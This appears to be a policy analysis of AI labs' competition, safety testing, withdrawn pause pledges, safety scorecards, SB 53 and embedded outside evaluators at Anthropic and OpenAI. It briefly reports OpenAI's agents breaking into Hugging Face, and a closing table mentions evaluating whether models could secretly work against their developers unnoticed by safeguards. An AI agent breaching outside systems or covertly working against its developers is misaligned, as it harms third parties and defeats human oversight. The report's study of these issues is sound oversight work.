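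These figures describe a hypothetical scenario, not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the competition so that racing labs choose a 50% share, so the model isn't evidence that real labs would race that hard. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25% rather than 75%, a lab demands about 7 times as much danger reduction as the group would, rather than 33 times. His split between causes is also uncertain because it depends on which change he makes first. Removing the commercial prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if he does that first, but only 39% if he first makes each lab count the full danger it adds.

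The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it leaves each lab's reasons for racing unchanged. The accord's audits could still reduce the risk by making labs work harder on safety. But when all the labs in the model spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they also race faster, and the risk falls only to about 54%.

### How long OpenAI tested its models

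The clearest sign that competition affects a lab would be that it tests its models less as rivals get closer. OpenAI's record up to 2025 fits this pattern. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o, launched that May, into about a week.

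In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter, who said the company was also spending fewer resources on testing. One tester called the shorter schedule "reckless" and thought OpenAI should have become more cautious.

Shorter testing isn't always worse, since a company can automate tests that people once did by hand, and a modest update needs less study than a new generation of models. But neither reason explains why the testers themselves were worried. OpenAI also spent six months testing GPT-4 when no rival had a comparable model, as one would expect if competition set the schedule. However, this evidence comes from one company, and OpenAI has since paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so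 it may no longer test models as it did in early 2025.

### Seven weeks at the top

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for about a year. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

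If a lab has a model that would take the lead today and waits six weeks to release it, the lab could lose most of the time in which it could advertise the best model in the world. This gives even a lab worried about safety a strong reason to release a model as soon as it can.

But the count probably overstates how often one company overtakes another, because it seems to follow individual models. GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released between December 2025 and April 2026, each scored higher than the best models that Anthropic and Google had on sale at the time. When one of them replaced another at the top, the lead stayed with OpenAI. Many of the margins are also tiny. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, with an uncertainty of several points on each. Customers would struggle to notice that difference, though a company might still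 advertise it.

### What close launch dates prove

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. On 22 September, ten days after Amodei's call for pacing, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later, according to Freedom Bunker.

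Two labs launching on the same day could easily be a coincidence. Epoch AI's table includes at least 14 launches by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the first half of 2026. If each lab had picked weekdays at random, there would be about a 40% chance of two different labs launching on the same day at least once. The actual chance should be higher, since 12 of the 14 launches fell on a Tuesday or a Thursday. At least one pair of launches within two days of each other, as in early September, would be more likely than not.

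Labs may also finish their models at similar times without watching one another. They buy new generations of chips as manufacturers release them, and a better chip can make a larger training run practical for several companies within a few months of each other. This could explain launches in the same month but not in the same hour, and it is a weaker explanation for Google, which designs its own AI chips.

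A gap of minutes is harder to attribute to chance or hardware. OpenAI probably had GPT-6 Sol ready and timed the announcement deliberately, unless both labs favour the same time of day for announcements. But once a company has finished testing a model, moving the announcement by a day doesn't make the model less safe. It would be worrying if a lab dropped a planned test because a rival was about to launch, but we can't tell that from launch dates alone. Evidence would have to come from inside the lab, such as a record of which tests staff planned and which they carried out.

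### Launches after the September call

The table lists the main launches between Amodei's two pacing essays, from 12 September to 30 November. Where no launch date is known, it gives a date by which the model was in use.

| Lab | Models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 (22 September); Fable 5.2, and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations only (9 November) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol (22 September); GPT-6.2 Astra (by 17 November); GPT-6.2 Sol (by 19 November) |
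| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (about 1 October); Gemini 4 Carbon (late October); Gemini 4 Hydrogen (by 18 November); Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |
| Meta | Muse models that reached the frontier (by 13 October) |
| Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab | Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November) |

The dates for the OpenAI models come from outsiders' use of them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a 17 November report on a test of GPT-6.2 Astra on the group's own work, and Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol'a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*, published two days later, compares GPT-6.2 Sol with Google's new model. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, so at least some outsiders had its successor about seven weeks later. This suggests that withholding GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI weeks of sales rather than months.

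Google released the most models. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts four Gemini 4 models in roughly seven weeks, the last of which replaced the first, Argon. But a new model doesn't necessarily advance the frontier. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) describes Neon as a model for complex tasks that customers run often, for which the flagship, Carbon, would be too slow or too expensive. The testing company Artificial Analysis considered Neon only slightly better than Carbon.

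When asked about Anthropic's launches, Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, said "We called for pacing, not pausing," which fairly describes what Amodei had asked for. Anthropic must also have begun work on Opus 5.5 well before 12 September. The launches are so far consistent with a sincere call to slow down, but they are no evidence that anyone had slowed down yet.

Other evidence suggests that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down much unless its rivals do. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases essential to staying at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that this spending is growing fourfold each year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Some of the money pays for serving customers, so the total isn't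 a direct measure of how hard Anthropic is racing its rivals. But higher spending increases its need for new models that people will pay for.

### What Meta and Google say about slowing down

Zuckerberg answered Amodei three days after the first essay. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, quotes him as saying that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." He argued that each company already has enough reason to slow down when safety requires it, because users won't want agents that disobey them and a lab that causes harm can expect lawsuits. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported on 26 September that he still believed AI firms could pause development over safety concerns.

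Zuckerberg offered Meta's own conduct as proof that labs can regulate themselves. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his claim that Meta delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security" and never asked other labs to do the same. He also said that Meta devotes most of its computing power to products instead of self-improving AI, and that it already uses independent evaluators in several areas.

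If Zuckerberg is right, a lab gains little by racing alone, because careless labs lose their customers, and no pact is needed. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files. It is less plausible for harm to people who aren't customers, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The threat of lawsuits helps with that kind of harm, but it can come late. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but if the claims were true, the threat of lawsuits didn't prevent years of harm. No company could pay the damages from a catastrophe of the kind Amodei describes.

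Muse's delay may still be a sacrifice, and at several months it would be longer than Anthropic's six weeks. But Meta had less to lose than a leading lab would, because Muse Spark, which it released in April, scored about three points below OpenAI's best model on Epoch AI's index. Outsiders have also learned about the reasons for the delay mainly from Zuckerberg, who mentioned the delay while arguing that labs don't need a joint slowdown.

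Competition law might prevent AI companies from coordinating a slowdown. On the day of Zuckerberg's post, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He has some reason for suspicion, because rivals that agree to develop products more slowly could also use the agreement to protect their profits. But if the labs are sincere, this suspicion makes it harder for them to slow down, because each has to guess what the others will do instead of agreeing on a plan.

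Google's position is less definite than Meta's. Demis Hassabis endorsed only the direction of Amodei's essay, and Google later signed the White House accord, which doesn't limit speed. Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that Amodei most wants to slow. Google then launched four models in seven weeks. A lab would release models at this pace if it never meant to slow down, but also if it wanted a joint slowdown and doubted that its rivals would take part.

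## Whether the labs have kept earlier safety promises

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing stronger models whenever it could not make them safe enough, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI have also missed, weakened or delayed commitments. This record is the closest thing to a test of whether the labs will keep their 2026 pledges.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

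The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed the Claude models of the time at level 2, for models with only early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to replicate themselves. Each level required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not put them in place.

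The company also ruled out two obvious excuses for not pausing. In a footnote, it wrote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not justify such risk from its own. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

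Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which responded to the British government's interest in such policies, called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the company's policy. But when Anthropic announced the policy, it described its commitments as a "current best guess" that would almost certainly need correcting. Readers could therefore expect the details to change, but they had little reason to expect Anthropic to drop the pause commitment.

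Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of the revisions. The main ones are below.

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three. Early signs of self-replication no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically. New threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research. |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to withstand sophisticated insiders. |
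| 3.0, February 2026 | No more promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside group with a say over Anthropic's board, can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers. |

Some of these changes came at convenient moments. Anthropic doubled the interval between tests after finishing one round three days late. The delay was trivial, and the company reported it without being asked. It also reported a more serious problem, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The May 2025 change is harder to excuse. Anthropic called it minor, but the company narrowed its security standard in the same month that it put level 3 safeguards into effect and had to meet that standard.

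Anthropic had also promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Nine months after activating level 3, Anthropic (2026) still described its higher levels as "largely undefined", although it had written down several of the abilities that would call for stricter safeguards.

To meet the policy's level 3 standard, Anthropic developed software filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it has kept improving them. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began with the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

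### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing, as Anthropic usually does, that if the company stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic added three difficulties. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a laboratory trial that might have settled how dangerous they were took so long that stronger models appeared before it finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone, since the research organisation RAND considers its highest security standard, level 5, "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that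 the company cited "heightened competition" in a blunter statement to Business Insider.

Ambiguous tests justify rewriting the tests, but they are a weak reason to give up pausing, because Anthropic already had a workable policy of applying the stricter safeguards when in doubt. The impossibility of some safeguards is an even weaker reason, because Anthropic wrote in 2023 that complying with the higher levels might take research breakthroughs, and it planned to pause until they came. It had also considered its rivals' behaviour and refused to treat it as an excuse.

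*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair description of the October 2024 version, which had a footnote allowing weaker safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. But the 2023 version had only the emergency exception, so people were right to read the original promise as binding on Anthropic whatever its competitors did.

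According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider all such promises by labs worthless. "Broke" is not quite accurate, because Anthropic openly withdrew the promise before it could stop the company from doing anything. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". Withdrawing the promise openly is more honest than breaking it secretly, but it is little comfort to anyone who joined or trusted the company because of the promise.

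### What the new version requires

Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and reports every three to six months on the risks of its models. It still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

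Neither situation is likely to arise. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up. A single careless rival would be enough to release it from the second promise. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, though nobody had disputed this.

Anthropic has kept several of its smaller promises. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months before the target date. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set this goal, so success was not assured, but the company itself judged whether it had met the goal.

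The old promise might have mattered a great deal that autumn. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought in November that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company had activated part of its safety policy by 19 November. Anthropic recommends in version 3.0 of the policy that any lab at that threshold have security of roughly RAND's level 4. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) says assessments place both OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or below. Anthropic admitted in August that it could not stop the most sophisticated state hackers, and said no other leading developer could either.

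Under a promise to pause until its safeguards were adequate, Anthropic might have had to stop training in November until its security improved. Instead, it chose to delay one training run by at least six weeks, partly for security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. This looks like what the old policy was meant to achieve, except that Anthropic decides when the delay ends. Nobody can be sure what the old policy would have required, because Anthropic might have defined level 4 more leniently.

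### A promise Anthropic may never have made

When Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, several people worried about AI complained that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier. The closest published wording is in Anthropic's March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, which explains that the company did not publish some of its research because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". That statement is about publishing research and does not clearly address releasing the world's best model.

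The stronger version of the promise comes from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly recalled Amodei telling him that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Other people remembered similar assurances, but none has produced a document. Meanwhile, TechCrunch reported in April 2023 on an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned a model ten times more capable than the best of the day. The pitch also suggested that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might become impossible to catch.

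If both accounts are accurate, worried supporters and investors heard rather different descriptions of the company. This does not prove a broken promise, because people easily misremember private remarks about intentions, and a listener may mistake a preference for a commitment. Amodei's "race to the top" also works best for a company near the front of the field, so the plan to compete there did not stay secret for long. The safest conclusion is that nobody should rely on a lab's unwritten promises.

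### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

OpenAI made its best-known safety promise in July 2023, when it wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superalignment, its term for the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. It set up a team to solve the problem within four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Several people familiar with the matter then told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI said it dissolved the team to spread the work across its research groups.

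OpenAI did not keep the team that was meant to use the promised computing power. This weakens the defence that the promise covered four years, so most of the computing power might have come later. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it had at the start is less than 1% of what it has three years later. OpenAI could have kept the promise in full and hardly noticed by 2026, which makes its failure to do so more damaging.

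In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

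The argument for the clause is that a safeguard does little good if criminals can get the same help from someone else's model. Critics objected that labs with such clauses could each weaken their safeguards in response to the others. Anthropic had made the same objection in 2023, when it ruled out using other companies' models as an excuse because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". If OpenAI used the clause, it would at least announce this publicly. But a single careless lab is enough to meet the clause's condition, and there has usually been at least one.

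By the summer of 2026, all the large American labs that had pledged to pause had retreated from that commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped such a pledge. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

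### Safety reports that came late

Publishing a report disrupts a lab's work much less than stopping it would, so labs have fewer excuses for not doing it. In 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, covering the models' capabilities and how the companies had tested them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later, followed by a fuller report. Google explained that the March release was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

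Google's excuse is partly reasonable, since a company may want to test a model on a limited audience before documenting it. But members of the public were already using the model. If a lab can postpone its report by calling a release experimental, it can decide for itself when the promise applies.

xAI did worse. At the Seoul summit in 2024 it promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. It produced a draft that month, said it would have a revised version within three months, missed that deadline and published one in August. In July it had released Grok 4 with no account of its safety tests. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this "reckless", though he works for a competitor and conceded that other labs' practices had problems too. An adviser to xAI said the company had in fact tested the model for dangerous abilities. A model card followed in August, about six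 weeks after the launch. The Chinese company Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu, still had no published framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### What the scorecards count

Individual cases can be picked to suit an argument, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had done what each item described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole group settled the rest.

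Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another, but only 17% fits its other figures, in which three companies met two of the three items and none met all three. The next-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

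The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, uses a different method. Seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators, including companies' survey answers, and graded each company in six areas. The institute then averaged their grades. The table shows both results, with index scores on a scale where a straight A is 4.0.

| Company | White House commitments (end of 2024) | Safety index (July 2026) |
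|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Google | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F (0.33) |

The widest gap between neighbouring companies in the ranking is between Google and Meta, and it is slightly larger than the gap between Anthropic and Google. No company got more than a D+ in what the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI.

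OpenAI's first place among the White House signatories shows the limits of such scores. It earned 25 of the 30 points on evidence from a period that included the collapse of the superalignment team, and it got the point for advancing AI safety research because it had published safety research. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports so that they could treat all the companies alike. They also credited constructive steps even where a company also did the opposite. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

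The method can also be too harsh. Most of the White House commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its model weights very well and still score zero because it did not disclose how. Companies also gained some points without doing anything extra. They averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images partly because half of them had no models that generated either. Every company also reports what its models can do, which it would presumably do anyway to sell them.

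The index's reviewers try harder to judge conduct, and they marked companies down for weakening their pause pledges. But the grades depend on how the experts weighed the evidence, and outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that a grade doesn't certify how safely a model behaves in use. The institute also has a side in the dispute, and its president, Max Tegmark, is among Anthropic's loudest critics. That is a reason for caution about the low grades, but it makes the institute's decision to rank Anthropic first more believable.

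### Expensive promises or badly designed ones

Critics conclude from this record that a lab keeps a promise until doing so conflicts with its interests. Defenders reply that the labs wrote their early promises before they understood the technology, and that openly revising a bad promise is better than complying with it in name only.

Anthropic's conduct gives the defence some support. The company says it considered keeping its promise to pause while defining levels 4 and 5 so loosely that it would never have to, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. A firm that cared only about appearances would probably have done it, since few outsiders would have understood the definitions well enough to object. Some of the labs' worst failures look bad partly because the promises were clear. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that many of the White House commitments were too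 vague for anyone to say what would count as keeping them, so nobody could show that a lab had broken them.

If the labs were mainly learning from experience, their revisions should have tightened the rules about as often as they loosened them. Anthropic did add a threshold for AI research in 2024 and later gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. But most of its tightening has been to rules about reporting and review, while most of its loosening has been to the rules about when it must stop, which are the expensive ones to follow.

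In 2023 Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. That promise is not among the governance commitments in version 3.0, and in the following months Anthropic signed enormous contracts for computing power that it mostly cannot cancel. A company that still wanted to be able to pause, and only thought its thresholds were badly drawn, would have kept the promise.

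Anthropic could also have replaced the pause with a smaller but still burdensome commitment, such as a fixed three-month delay at each threshold while it asked governments to act. Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, complains that companies are now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates what Anthropic wrote, but version 3.0 leaves the possibility open. If the industry's models pose a high risk and Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because others will, it must explain itself publicly and get the approval of its board and its trust, but it does not have to stop.

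The labs that talk most about safety have done better than the others in some ways and no better in others. Anthropic publishes more than its competitors, carried out the level 3 safeguards it had promised, and comes first or second on both scorecards. But it backed away from its commitment to stop, as the other labs did. OpenAI, which also began as a safety project, is responsible for the clearest broken promise. Counting broken promises would be unfair to both labs, however, because it favors labs that promise less. DeepSeek, for example, has published no safety framework that it could later weaken.

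### When a promise becomes enforceable

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the labs' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents to the state, and not retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns. A lab that doesn't follow its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

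The penalty under SB 53 is tiny for Anthropic, which took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A finding that a lab broke the law would probably hurt more, because customers and investors would hear about it. More importantly, the law punishes a lab for secretly breaking a promise but lets it write its own framework and change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented it.

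Enforcement also depends on how clearly the lab has written its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3 Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. SB 53 now lets the state attorney general take up such disputes, which gives labs a reason to keep their wording loose.

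Anthropic also limited what the law can hold it to by writing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and similar laws, and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The company says it wants the policy to focus on the measures that matter most, and that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while laws such as SB 53 may define the term with specific thresholds. In a list of complaints that thezvi reprinted, Nathan Calvin describes the compliance framework as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. That is a serious gap because internal use can begin early. In a later post, thezvi complains that Anthropic has shown it will write one submission for the law and another "for real".

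Anthropic can reasonably answer that if every ambitious goal became a legal duty, its lawyers would tell it to stop publishing such goals, and the public would learn less about what it was trying to do. The voluntary policy is also partly subject to the law, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But the split between voluntary and legally binding commitments means that California cannot enforce most of the promises people quote when they praise Anthropic.

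A legislature can deal with this by deciding what a framework must contain. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills before Congress in early December that would let the federal government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. Under such a law, a lab could rewrite its own policy but would still have to satisfy the regulator.

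## Whether a slowdown could be checked and enforced

A regulator could enforce a slowdown only if it knew what the labs were doing, but outsiders can't see when a training run begins or which model a lab's researchers are using. Amodei therefore calls embedding evaluators in the labs the key step in verifying any promise to pace development. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

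### How METR measured Anthropic's speed

METR has shown how much an outsider can learn about a lab. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took about 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

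In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that this project began well before Amodei promised embedded evaluators and was separate from them. It is still the closest thing to a trial of embedded evaluators. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, internal surveys, and counts of the code that staff and AI had produced, and it held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, according to thezvi, who quotes the report at length.

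To measure speed, METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It calculated how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 and divided that by the earlier rate.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
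| The same index with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The analysis with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR then looked for the cause of the speed-up, and was confident that Anthropic's computing power for training had not started growing faster. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up is a guess based on interviews, surveys and other internal evidence. Some of that evidence was poor. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. The index is also limited because it covers tasks that are easy to mark, and models may be improving faster on these than on other work.

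Outsiders who tested only the models on sale would have missed part of the change. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Even with this access, METR's estimate is too imprecise to enforce a speed limit. Suppose a law barred labs from improving their models more than 1.5 times as fast as they did before October 2025. METR's best estimate would put Anthropic over the limit, but Anthropic's lawyers could choose a defensible analysis that put it well under. A regulator would do better to limit things that can be checked with a date or a yes-or-no answer, such as when a training run starts or whether researchers have used a particular model.

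### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing parts. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

McCandlish conceded that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but withholding the details would also help a company stay ahead of its competitors. A regulator could avoid the problem by reading the full report in confidence. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested.

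METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just under two and added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

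The public wording, "not yet by a factor of two", sounds much more certain than the private version, and only someone with access to both could have pointed this out. The public statement wasn't clearly false, though, and Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic, its host, which suggests that it is not only trying to please the company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the claim anyway because of other evidence, including its own tests.

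### How close evaluators get to an employee's access

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team the access Amodei had promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR team can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

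Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators. METR has the highest, which few others will get. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic chooses the evaluators, and no law stops it from choosing different ones next year. There are also only six of them in a company of about 5,300, or roughly one for every 880 employees. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, backed by decades of established practice. Six evaluators can't read everything, but they might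 not need to if they only have to check something as simple as whether a training run has started.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, which thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
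| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
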